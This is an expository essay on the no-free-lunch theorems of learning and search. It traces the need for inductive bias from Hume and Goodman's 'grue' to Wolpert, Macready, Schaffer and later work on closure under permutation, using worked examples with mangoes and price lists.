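# No-free-lunch theorems and whether the structure of the world favours some inductive biases

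## The need for a bias in learning, from Hume to 1990

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning and search. In their best-known form, which dates from the 1990s, no method of learning from examples beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Yet people, animals and machines learn from examples all the time, often very well. The usual explanation is that the problems they meet are a small and orderly part of the possible ones, and that successful learners favour the kinds of answers these problems tend to have. Computer scientists call this tendency an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction to another when both fit the data seen so far. They disagree about whether any single bias is good everywhere.

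*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by their colour and softness. The mangoes she has already bought and tasted are her training set. The target function is the true rule that links colour and softness to "good" or "bad". A learner is any rule that takes a training set and returns predictions for new cases.

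Sterkenburg and colleagues measure a learner's success by the chance that it misjudges a mango picked at random from the same supply. That mango may have the same colour and softness as one in the training examples, so a learner can do better partly by memorising. Off-training-set error excludes such repeats by measuring the error rate only on inputs that were not among the training examples.

A distribution over problems gives the probability that a learner will face each target function, and it is a fact about the world. A prior also assigns probabilities to target functions, but it is part of the learner and is set before any data arrive. The two can differ, and a learner whose prior is far from the real distribution will usually learn slowly or badly.

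### Hume's problem

The problem of justifying predictions from past experience goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who published it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and gave a shorter version in 1748 in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, which Luminarium reprints. In his example, bread of a certain colour and consistency has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Hume grants that everyone makes this inference, but asks what reasoning supports it.

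In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson reconstructs Hume's answer as a dilemma. The step from old loaves to new ones presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which she calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume recognises only two kinds of argument that could establish it. Demonstrative arguments, like those of geometry, establish only what cannot be denied without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in snow that tastes of salt or trees that flourish in December. Probable arguments rest on experience. To argue that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is another inference from past to future, so it assumes the principle in question. Hume calls this "going in a circle". He attributes people's expectation that the loaf will nourish them to custom, or habit, which he regards as a kind of instinct.

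Philosophers have attacked both halves of the dilemma. One reply, which bears directly on machine learning, is that a demonstrative argument might show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish, even if it cannot show that it will. But calculating a probability requires a prior, and two priors that could both be described as ignorance can give very different answers. If someone treats every possible sequence of nourishing and useless loaves as equally likely, the probability that the next loaf is good is still one half after a hundred good loaves, so they have learned nothing. If someone instead assumes that loaves have a fixed but unknown chance of nourishing, and treats every value of that chance as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 101/102 after the same hundred loaves.

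Modern statistical theory does not avoid this problem. Its guarantees assume that training examples and future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption.

### Which similarities count

Even if we accept Hume's principle and expect more of the same, we don't yet have a usable rule, as Hume himself noticed, because only some resemblances support predictions. He wrote that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects every egg to taste the same.

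The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened this problem in lectures at the University of London in May 1953, which became part of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Given some future time *t*, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The rule of expecting more of the same, applied to the same evidence, can thus give two different predictions about the first emerald examined after *t*. It should be green if the pattern is greenness, but blue if the pattern is grueness.

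Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. He added a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. To a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" looks contrived, since it means grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. Logic alone does not settle which pair of words is basic. The problem also arises without odd colour words. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman said. He pointed out to his audience that every word they had heard him speak came before the final sentence of the lecture, and that this perfect regularity gave them no reason to expect the same of every word still to come.

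Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, trace the no-free-lunch theorems back to Hume and Goodman, and their worked example is in effect grue with numbers. An unknown function takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to another number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must say where 0 goes. The natural guess is *f*₁(*x*) = *x*, which gives 0. But the function

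*f*₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), taking the remainder on division by 19,

fits equally well, because the product vanishes at all three observed points, and it gives 9.

Family size gives no reason to prefer *f*₁ to *f*₂. Statistical theory does give a reason to prefer small families, since a large one can fit almost any data by accident, but both functions belong to small families of the same size. There are 19² = 361 straight lines, which include *f*₁, and 361 functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, which include *f*₂. The second family looks rigged to someone who already prefers straight lines, but if *f*₂ were the truth, the family of straight lines would fail.

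Goodman's solution was that valid predictions use the predicates that people have already used to describe and predict the world. "Green" has a long record of such use, while "grue" has none. He thought this was all the justification induction could have, because in his view people justify rules of deduction the same way, by bringing them into agreement with the inferences they accept. W. V. Quine later traced people's sense of what resembles what to natural selection, a source deeper than language. Goodman's proposal does separate green from grue, but as advice to a learner it only describes a bias that English speakers already have. It gives no reason why emeralds dug up after *t* should conform to that bias.

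### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that a learner cannot avoid choosing among similarities by counting all of them. If all predicates count equally, any two distinct objects share the same number of them, so a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is. The result is known as the "theorem of the ugly duckling", after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

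An example with three birds, the swans S and T and the duckling D, shows why. With no prior view about which groupings are natural, one has to admit all eight classes that the birds can form, including the empty one.

| Pair | Classes containing both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | {S,T}, {S,T,D} | {S}, {S,D} | {T}, {T,D} | {D}, { } |
| S and D | {S,D}, {S,T,D} | {S}, {S,T} | {D}, {T,D} | {T}, { } |
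| T and D | {T,D}, {S,T,D} | {T}, {S,T} | {D}, {S,D} | {S}, { } |

If every subset of *n* objects counts as a class, there are 2ⁿ classes. Any two objects are both in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects may be in or out. For example, ten birds form 1,024 classes, and any two of the birds are both in 256 of them.

Ordinary predicates can define {T,D}, so it is a property and not just a list. Suppose S and D swim on the left of the pond and T on the right. Then T and D are exactly the birds that satisfy "is a swan or is on the left, but not both". One can call that predicate artificial and "is a swan" basic, but the choice is reversible, as it is with green and grue. If one starts from "on the left" and the artificial predicate, "is a swan" becomes the compound, because a swan is a bird that satisfies exactly one of the two. Watanabe noticed the similarity, and in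 *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) he offered a general theorem that covers both Goodman's emeralds and his own duckling.

Nobody believes that everything is equally like everything else, so the argument for it must be wrong somewhere. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) considers where. Many philosophers have blamed infinity, since any two things share infinitely many properties, but the three birds show that the problem arises even with finitely many. Others deny that every predicate picks out a genuine property. David Armstrong admitted conjunctive properties but no negative or disjunctive ones, and Blumson argues that on this view each thing has at most one property, so any two different things resemble each other to degree zero. Blumson's own remedy is to keep all the properties and weight them by naturalness or importance. Goodman had complained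 that importance shifts with every change of context and interest, which may be a serious objection for a metaphysician who wants one true scale of resemblance. A learner can use weights that shift in this way, but it needs some set of weights, and counting shared properties can't supply them.

### Mitchell's unbiased learner

The same point reached machine learning in a short paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), reprinted in the 1990 collection *Readings in Machine Learning*. As quoted by Gordon and desJardins, Mitchell used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than strict consistency with the examples. He argued that a learner without bias can only recall its examples.

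If mangoes differ only in two binary features, colour (brown or green) and texture (soft or hard), there are four kinds of mango and 2⁴ = 16 possible target functions. An unbiased learner starts with all sixteen and eliminates those that conflict with what it has tasted. After it has tasted two kinds, four functions remain, and for each untasted kind, two predict "good" and two predict "bad". After three kinds, two functions remain, and they disagree about the fourth. The remaining functions agree only about kinds the learner has already tasted, so a vote on any other kind always ties. Any rule that breaks the tie in favour of one answer, such as always saying "good", is a bias.

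Ebtekar and colleagues count the functions that fit the data for a problem of any size. With *n* inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already seen, there are kⁿ⁻ᵐ such functions, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to any given unseen input. In the example with 19 numbers, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of those send 0 to any given value. A learner whose prior treats all functions as equally likely therefore assigns probability 1/*k* to each label at every unseen input, however many other inputs it has seen.

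Mitchell's definition covers two different kinds of bias. One is a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses from the start. Suppose a shopper considers only straight-line boundaries between good and bad mangoes. If the good ones are those of middling softness, she will never learn the right rule, however many she tastes. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a learner with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot express, and they proposed a framework in which the learner extends its language as it goes.

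A preference bias ranks the hypotheses without excluding any, so the learner turns to a lower-ranked one only when the evidence against those above it is strong enough. A mistaken ranking therefore tends to increase the number of examples needed, while a mistaken exclusion can be permanent. A prior can exclude a target function by giving it probability zero and rank the rest by giving them unequal positive probabilities.

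### Simplicity as description length

People most often propose ranking by simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest. Neither maxim includes a measure of simplicity. In the 1960s several mathematicians arrived at one, including Ray Solomonoff, who based a general theory of prediction on it in 1964, and Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom it is named.

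The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of an object encoded as a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a program of a few words prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there is hardly any way to produce it except to write it out.

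The phrase "in a fixed programming language" matters because a string's complexity depends on the language. A program in one general-purpose language will run in another if a translator is put in front of it, so a string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. This difference hardly matters for very long strings, but it can change which of two short strings is simpler. A language with a built-in command for "grue" would make grue the simple hypothesis and green the complicated one. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any prior corresponds to a code in which a string of probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. Goodman's question about which words are basic then becomes a question about which programming language to use.

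One fact about complexity holds in every language, because it depends only on counting. Take the 2ⁿ strings of length *n* and ask how many have a program at least *k* bits shorter than themselves. Such a program has at most *n* − *k* bits. There is one program of length 0, at most two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

programs in all. Each outputs at most one string. So fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ of the 2ⁿ strings can be that compressible, which is less than one in 2ᵏ⁻¹. Fewer than one string in a thousand shrinks by 11 bits, and fewer than one in a million by 21, whether the strings are a hundred bits long or a billion.

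The count applies to target functions as well. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible inputs, so a target function can be written as a string of 1,024 bits, one label for each input. Fewer than one such function in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than that. If every target function were equally likely, a learner that favoured functions with short descriptions would be favouring targets that almost never occur.

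## The no-free-lunch theorems, 1992 to 1997

If every target function is equally likely, no preference, whether for short descriptions or long ones, improves predictions about new inputs. In the 1990s this observation became a set of theorems. David Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) proves that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify expecting a rule that fits its training set to do well on other inputs. Wolpert, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and then at the Santa Fe Institute, concluded that anyone who trains a neural network and relies on it for new cases is making an assumption about the physical universe. He credits the name "no-free-lunch theorems" to the computer scientist David Haussler, according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021).

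### The theorem for learning from examples

Suppose mangoes differ in three yes-or-no features, such as colour, texture and smell, which makes eight kinds. A shopper has tasted five kinds and must predict whether each of the other three is good or bad. There are 2³ = 8 target functions that still fit what she knows. The table gives the number of correct predictions for two learners, one that predicts "good, good, good" for the untasted kinds and another that predicts "good, bad, good".

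| True labels of the untasted kinds | Correct for "good, good, good" | Correct for "good, bad, good" |
|---|---|---|
| good, good, good | 3 | 2 |
| good, good, bad | 2 | 1 |
| good, bad, good | 2 | 3 |
| good, bad, bad | 1 | 2 |
| bad, good, good | 2 | 1 |
| bad, good, bad | 1 | 0 |
| bad, bad, good | 1 | 2 |
| bad, bad, bad | 0 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 12, so both learners average 1.5 correct out of 3, the same as guessing by coin toss. Each also beats the other on four of the eight functions. Any other set of three predictions would give the same scores in a different order, because for any subset of the predictions, exactly one of the eight functions makes those predictions wrong and the others right. So every learner gets all three right on one function, two right on three functions, one right on three and none right on one. This holds however the learner used the labels of the five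 tasted kinds to arrive at its predictions.

Feedback between predictions makes no difference either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts on three mornings in a row whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and who learns the answer each day before making the next prediction. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Every learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

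The general proof builds on the count in the previous section, by which each of the *k* possible labels occurs, at any one unseen input, in an equal share of the functions that fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts there is therefore right in a fraction 1/*k* of them. The same fraction holds at every unseen input, so it also holds for an average over the unseen inputs, even if some of them turn up more often than others. And since it holds for every possible labelling of the training set, it holds for the average over all target functions:

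average off-training-set error = 1 − 1/*k*, for every learner.

A learner that makes some of its choices at random is a mixture of learners that do not, so it has the same average.

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, put the result in terms borrowed from physics. If guessing counts as zero, positive performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of negative performance in others. His setting allows for noise, so that the same kind of mango can be good one day and bad the next. As Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, restates it, a learning situation consists of a finite set of inputs, a probability *P* that each input turns up, and a list *V* with the probability of a positive label at each input. For any *P*, any two learners L₀ and L₁, and any training set too small to contain every input that can turn up,

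∫ [accuracy(L₀, *V*) − accuracy(L₁, *V*)] d*V* = 0,

where accuracy counts only unseen inputs and the integral gives equal weight to every possible list *V*. Only the labels need this even treatment. The inputs can have any distribution, so knowing which mangoes are common doesn't help.

Wolpert (1996) gave the fullest treatment, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. He showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learners A and B, there are "as many" targets on which A has lower expected off-training-set error than B as there are targets on which the reverse holds. The same is true of priors over targets. The result requires a measure of error that treats all mistakes alike, such as the misclassification rate.

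The result also depends on leaving the training inputs out of the score. Suppose two shoppers have each tasted five of the eight kinds and guess the other three. One remembers the five correctly, and the other gives the opposite answer for each. Over all eight kinds, the first averages 6.5 correct and the second 1.5. Learners do differ on average when training inputs count, but only because of their answers for inputs they have already seen.

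### Two curves through three points

In the earlier example with 19 numbers, *f*₁(*x*) = *x* and the cubic *f*₂ both fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11. Because 19 is prime, the two functions agree only at those three inputs. If one of them is the truth, a learner that chooses the other gets all sixteen remaining inputs wrong. Averaged over every function that fits the observations, the number of correct predictions on those sixteen inputs is 16/19, or about 0.84, for either choice.

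One might hope to do better by considering fewer functions. Ebtekar and colleagues consider the family of all polynomials of degree three or less, which has 19⁴ = 130,321 members, a tiny part of the 19¹⁹ possible functions. Exactly nineteen of its members fit the three observations, namely

*x* + *a*(*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), for *a* = 0, 1, …, 18.

At any unseen input, these nineteen functions give nineteen different values. Someone who knew only that the true function was in this family would still have no idea what value it gives at 0. A fourth observation would determine *a* and therefore every remaining value, whereas if every function were possible, it would reveal only the value at that one input. So a restriction helps when it ties the unseen labels to the seen ones and suits the true function. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a preference for low-degree polynomials does very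 badly on the function that equals 0 for inputs 0 to 9 and 10 for all larger inputs, which most people would also call simple.

Testing a guess on fresh data does not solve the problem. Suppose a learner picks one of the fitting functions at random and checks it against five inputs it set aside. The function will pass about once in 2.5 million tries. But if all functions are equally likely, one that passes is no more likely than before to be right about the eleven remaining inputs.

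### Cross-validation and its opposite

Practitioners usually choose between learners by cross-validation. They train each candidate on part of the data, measure its errors on the rest, repeat this with other splits, and choose the candidate with the lowest error. Anti-cross-validation chooses the candidate with the highest error instead. For a fixed list of candidates, each procedure turns a training set into predictions, so each is itself a learner and the theorem applies to both.

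Suppose four of the five mangoes in the earlier example were good and one was bad, and the candidates are "always good" and "always bad". "Always good" has a cross-validation error of one fifth, so cross-validation chooses it, while anti-cross-validation chooses "always bad". There are eight ways to label the three untasted kinds. "Always good" is more accurate in the four where at least two kinds are good, and "always bad" is more accurate in the other four.

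Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation to the scientific method, in which researchers test theories with experiments done after the theories were formulated. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the opposite, choosing the theory that does worst on the new experiments, and he grants that it is difficult to construct a target on which that approach wins. In his view, the universal preference for cross-validation must therefore reflect an assumption about which problems the world contains. Scientists argue about whether to favour smooth functions or short programs, but nobody argues about this assumption, and nobody has written it down. The theorem shows that logic and the data alone can't justify cross-validation, but it gives no reason to stop using it.

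### When the kind of error matters

Wolpert published a companion paper in the same year, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, on how learners can differ before any data arrive. One difference depends on how errors are penalised. Suppose the label of an unseen input is a whole number from 0 to 18, with each equally likely. Guesses of 9 and 0 are each wrong 18 times in 19, but if the penalty is the square of the distance from the truth, it averages 30 for a guess of 9 and 111 for a guess of 0. Averaged over all possible targets, a learner that guesses near the middle therefore has a lower squared error than one that guesses near the extremes.

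The counting proof fails here because it requires every guess to have the same total penalty over all possible true labels, which is true of misclassification but not of squared error. But this free lunch does not come from learning. Wolpert also showed that, even under squared error, any learner has the same average penalty as a "randomized" version of itself, which makes the same guesses in the same proportions but ignores the data when deciding which to make.

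Learners with the same average performance can also differ in the sizes of their wins and losses. If A beats B by three points on one problem and B beats A by one point on each of three others, their averages are equal, but only A wins by a wide margin. Wolpert found that cross-validation may have this kind of advantage over anti-cross-validation, even when performance is measured by misclassification. In 2020 he still described this as speculation about why people might be right to use cross-validation. Nobody had shown that the advantage exists for the candidates and data sets that practitioners use.

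### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a parallel result for search, in which a method tries candidates one at a time and looks for one with a low cost. Suppose a shopper wants a cheap mango, and ten stalls each charge $1, $2 or $3. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible price lists. A search method is any rule that chooses the next stall from the stalls already visited and the prices seen there, without going back to a stall. The theorem is that

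Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

for any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂. Here *f* is a price list, *m* is the number of stalls visited, and *d* is a record of the prices in the order the shopper finds them. The sum runs over all price lists.

Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on *m*, but for methods that make no random choices, it can be shown by counting price lists. For example, a method that produces the record $3, $2, $2, $1 picks its first stall before it has seen any price, so that stall must charge $3. That price determines the second stall, which must charge $2, and so on. After four visits, four entries of the price list are fixed, and each of the other six can be any of the three prices, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 lists. Every method produces this record on exactly 729 lists, though not on the same ones. In general, the number of lists is |Y|^(|X|−*m*),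 where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of possible costs.

Since every record is equally common for every method, any score that depends only on the record has the same distribution for all methods, not just the same average. For example, a shopper who makes four visits finds a $1 mango on 65 of every 81 price lists, whether the shopper is trying to find low prices or high ones.

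The theorem counts visits to new candidates and ignores computing time, so a fast method can still be better than a slow one. It doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use information about the cost of partial solutions. It also doesn't extend to some cases of co-evolution, in which candidates play against each other. Wolpert and Macready later found free lunches in such cases. They did prove a similar theorem for costs that change during the search, averaged over all the ways those costs could change. Methods can still differ for one particular kind of change. For example, if every price moves one stall to the right after each visit, a shopper who also moves one stall to the right will see the same price every time.

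Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper also includes a result in which they hold the problem fixed and average over methods. They consider someone who has run two methods on the problem for a while and must choose one to continue with. On average over all pairs of methods that could have produced the results so far, choosing the one that has done better gives no advantage. A method's good record on a problem is evidence that it will keep doing well there only if one assumes something about how the methods relate to the problem.

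### What the uniform average means

Critics quickly objected to the equal weights. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, because it adds up performance without regard to how often each target occurs. They proposed weighting each target by its probability. Performance weighted this way is conserved only if the universe has certain symmetries, which they saw no reason to expect.

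Giving every target function the same probability is a strong assumption, since it amounts to labelling each input by a separate toss of a fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore call it an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, and they reject Wolpert's early conclusion that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, calls this uniform prior "induction-hostile".

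Wolpert replies that he never recommended the uniform distribution as a belief about the world, and that he uses it as a tool for comparing learners. The comparison rests on a formula from the 1997 paper, in which the actual distribution over problems, P(*f*), takes the place of equal weights:

P(*d* | *m*, *a*) = Σ_f P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) P(*f*).

One factor in each term describes the method and the other describes the world. The method does well if it tends to produce good records on common problems. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods that suit the maps researchers care about, although nobody has written down the distribution of those maps.

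The world is not uniform, but on this view that fact alone does not justify a choice of method, since a world in which most targets favour anti-cross-validation would not be uniform either. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure justifies a choice only if people know what the structure is and build it into the method. They support this with a second average, taken over all possible distributions P(*f*) instead of over functions. By symmetry, each function has the same probability in that average, so all methods tie again. Anyone who rejects equal weights for functions can reject equal weights for distributions on the same grounds, so the second result is not fully independent of the first. The logical point stands without it, though, because some unequal weightings also leave all methods tied. This happens, for instance, when each price is an independent draw from the same lopsided distribution,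 or more generally when shuffling the candidates does not change the probability of any problem.

### A worst-case version

Sterkenburg points out in lecture slides that the sceptical conclusion does not need the uniform distribution, and that many modern versions of the theorem do without it. *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, gives one such version. For any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, and any training size *m* below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution of labelled inputs that a single function labels perfectly, but on which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Another learner succeeds on the same problem, for example one that always returns that function.

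The proof uses the counting argument as a step. It takes 2*m* inputs, each equally likely to turn up. The training set contains at most half of them, and on the others the learner is wrong half the time, averaged over all 2²ᵐ ways to label the inputs. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so for at least one labelling its average error over training sets is also at least 1/4. On that labelling, the error must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because with any smaller probability *p* the average could be at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8, which is less than 1/4.

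This version assumes nothing about which problems are common, and it shows only that no learner can succeed on every problem with a training set of that size. On its own it does not make all learners equal, because one learner might fail on a few strange problems and another on nearly every problem. It also does not rule out success in the long run, because the problem a learner fails on can depend on *m*. Even a learner that only memorises will eventually learn any finite, noise-free problem.

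Statistical learning theory avoids the difficulty by guaranteeing less. Sterkenburg (2026) gives the standard definition in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. A family of functions is learnable if, for any margin of error and level of confidence, some sample size is enough for the learner to come within that margin of the best function *in the family*, with that confidence, whatever the true distribution. By the worst-case theorem, the family of all functions on an infinite set of inputs is not learnable. The family of straight lines is learnable, but if the truth is the cubic *f*₂, the learner is only guaranteed to find a line about as good as the best line, and every line may fit badly.

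Wolpert argued in 1996 that fitting a large sample does not guarantee low off-training-set error, even when the fit comes from a small family, such as lines, that seldom fits by accident. The 19-value example shows why. Ten labels chosen at random will lie on a straight line about once in 17 billion times, so a learner that has not yet seen any data can expect such accidents to be rare. Once it has seen ten points on a line, the chance that this is an accident depends on how common lines are among the problems it might face. If all 19¹⁹ functions are equally likely, true lines are far rarer than the accidents, and the next point is on the line with probability 1/19.

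## The sets of problems to which the theorems apply, 1998 to 2010

Wolpert and Macready proved their search theorem for the set of all possible functions. Nobody needs to solve all possible problems, so after 1997 researchers asked for which smaller sets all search methods also perform equally well on average. This happens exactly when shuffling the candidates of any function in the set always gives another function in the set.

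### Closure under permutation

Suppose three mango stalls, A, B and C, each charge $1 or $2, so there are eight possible price lists. Shuffling a list rearranges its three prices among the stalls, which can change which stalls sell the cheap mangoes but not how many do. Each row of the table contains all the shuffled versions of every list in it.

| Stalls charging $1 | Price lists (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
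| None | (2, 2, 2) |
| One | (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2), (2, 2, 1) |
| Two | (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) |
| Three | (1, 1, 1) |

A set of functions is closed under permutation if, for every function *f* in the set and every rearrangement π of the inputs, the set also contains the function *f*(π(*x*)). In the example, a closed set contains either all of a row or none of it.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001), in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length*, proved that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. As in the original theorem, this equality holds for every performance measure based on the function values found.

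The second row of the table shows why closure is enough. A shopper who visits all three stalls could work out the price list from her rule and the prices she met, in order, so the three lists must give her three different records. One $1 price and two $2 prices can come in only three orders, so every method produces each order exactly once. Removing the list on which C is cheap shows why closure is necessary. A shopper who starts at A then finds a $1 mango on her first visit half the time, while one who starts at C never does.

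In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face-down. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other. If *n* of the |X| candidates are acceptable and every arrangement is equally likely, any method must check (|X| + 1)/(*n* + 1) candidates on average to find an acceptable one. The average is 26.5 cards for the ace of spades and 10.6 for an ace of any suit.

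A closed set can be small and contain only simple functions. Suppose exactly one stall in a million charges $1. Each of the million possible price lists can be described very briefly, by giving the number of the cheap stall. Yet the set of lists is closed, and every method needs about half a million visits on average to find that stall. So the theorem can still apply when only simple functions are considered.

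### What the rarity of closed sets shows

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, counted the closed sets. Any closed set is a choice of whole rows from a table like the one above. Four rows give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, while the eight price lists form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets altogether. In general the number of rows is the binomial coefficient

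C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|),

where |Y| is the number of possible values. Eight stalls and two prices give nine rows and 511 closed sets, out of 2²⁵⁶ − 1 sets in all. That is about 4 in 10⁷⁵.

From this Igel and Toussaint concluded that, for someone who cares about only some of the possible functions, the theorem's condition fails with a probability close to one "if F is chosen uniformly", where F is the set of those functions. This is a large proviso, because choosing a set uniformly means tossing a fair coin for each function to decide whether it belongs, and nobody's problems arise that way. The count relies on giving every set of functions equal weight, although critics had already objected to giving every function equal weight.

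A set can also fail the condition by very little. With twenty stalls and two prices, there are about a million price lists. If half of them are chosen at random, the resulting set is almost certainly not closed. But the average scores of two methods fixed in advance will typically differ on that set by no more than about a thousandth of the full range of scores. Closed sets are rare, so exact ties are unusual, but that rarity doesn't measure how much the choice of method matters.

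Igel and Toussaint acknowledged that their results do not quantify how much methods differ. They wrote that violating the condition only makes a "free appetizer" possible, a phrase they took from Droste, Jansen and Wegener. A violation guarantees that two methods differ on some score, but it may be a score that nobody uses.

They also argued that the few closed sets are not the ones that matter in practice. In most real problems, some candidates are neighbours and others are not, and the values of neighbours obey some constraint. Suppose the three stalls stand in a row and charge $1, $2 or $3, and adjacent stalls never differ by more than $1. The list ($1, $2, $3) is possible but its shuffled version ($1, $3, $2) is not, so the set is not closed. A shopper who finds that A charges $3 should try C next, because C charges $1 in one of the five remaining lists and B charges $1 in none. A limit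 on the number of local minima, which are candidates cheaper than all their neighbours, also prevents the set from being closed if it rules out the most rugged arrangements of the same prices.

This argument is stronger than the count because it rests on a claim about real problems that people can check. However, it does not identify a good method for every set that fails the condition. If neighbouring stalls always had very different prices, the set would not be closed either, but a shopper who had just found a high price should then go next door. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that when neighbours have similar values, local search, which moves from a candidate to its neighbours, beats blind search, which picks candidates at random, under certain circumstances.

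### Unequal probabilities and short descriptions

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, dropped the requirement that all functions be equally likely. They proved that all methods tie exactly when any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. Rows of the table that are not shuffled versions of each other can have different probabilities. Suppose exactly one stall is cheap on 60% of days, two on 30%, none on 5% and all three on 5%. The methods still tie if a lone cheap stall is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the same is true of a lone expensive one. A shopper who knows only how many stalls are cheap can predict how long her search will take, but she needs to know something about where they are to shorten it.

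Igel and Toussaint added that a distribution picked at random would satisfy this condition with probability zero. The objections to the count apply here too. Nobody has shown that the real distribution over problems resembles one picked at random. And if A were the only cheap stall with probability 0.334 instead of one third, there would no longer be an exact tie, but the difference to the shopper would be tiny.

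Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result*, restated the condition in terms of learning. Let *S* be everything a searcher has seen so far. All methods tie exactly when

P(*f*(*xᵢ*) = *y* | *S*) = P(*f*(*xⱼ*) = *y* | *S*)

for every value *y*, every possible *S* and every two unvisited candidates *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*. In other words, whatever the searcher has seen, it never gives a reason to try one new candidate before another.

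Streeter's examples show how much this rules out. In one, a searcher has tested a thousand candidates from each of two large families, and the members of each family share a stretch of code. The tested candidates have an average fitness of 0.7 in the first family and 0.3 in the second. If the theorem applies, that gap is a coincidence and the next candidate from either family is equally likely to be the fitter one, though almost anyone would bet on the first family. Likewise, two candidates that share 98% of their genes are no more likely to have similar fitness than two that share 2%.

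He then considered functions that a computer program of limited length can compute. For example, a very short program can produce a list of prices for a thousand stalls that alternate between $1 and $2. The list has nearly 2⁹⁹⁵ shuffled versions, but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs have 900 bits or less. The set of all lists that programs of at most 900 bits can produce therefore contains the alternating list but leaves out most of its shuffled versions, so the theorem fails for that set. For candidates of 32 bytes and fitness values of one byte, Streeter showed that the theorem fails for any limit from the length of one simple program up to about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits, which is more than any computer could store.

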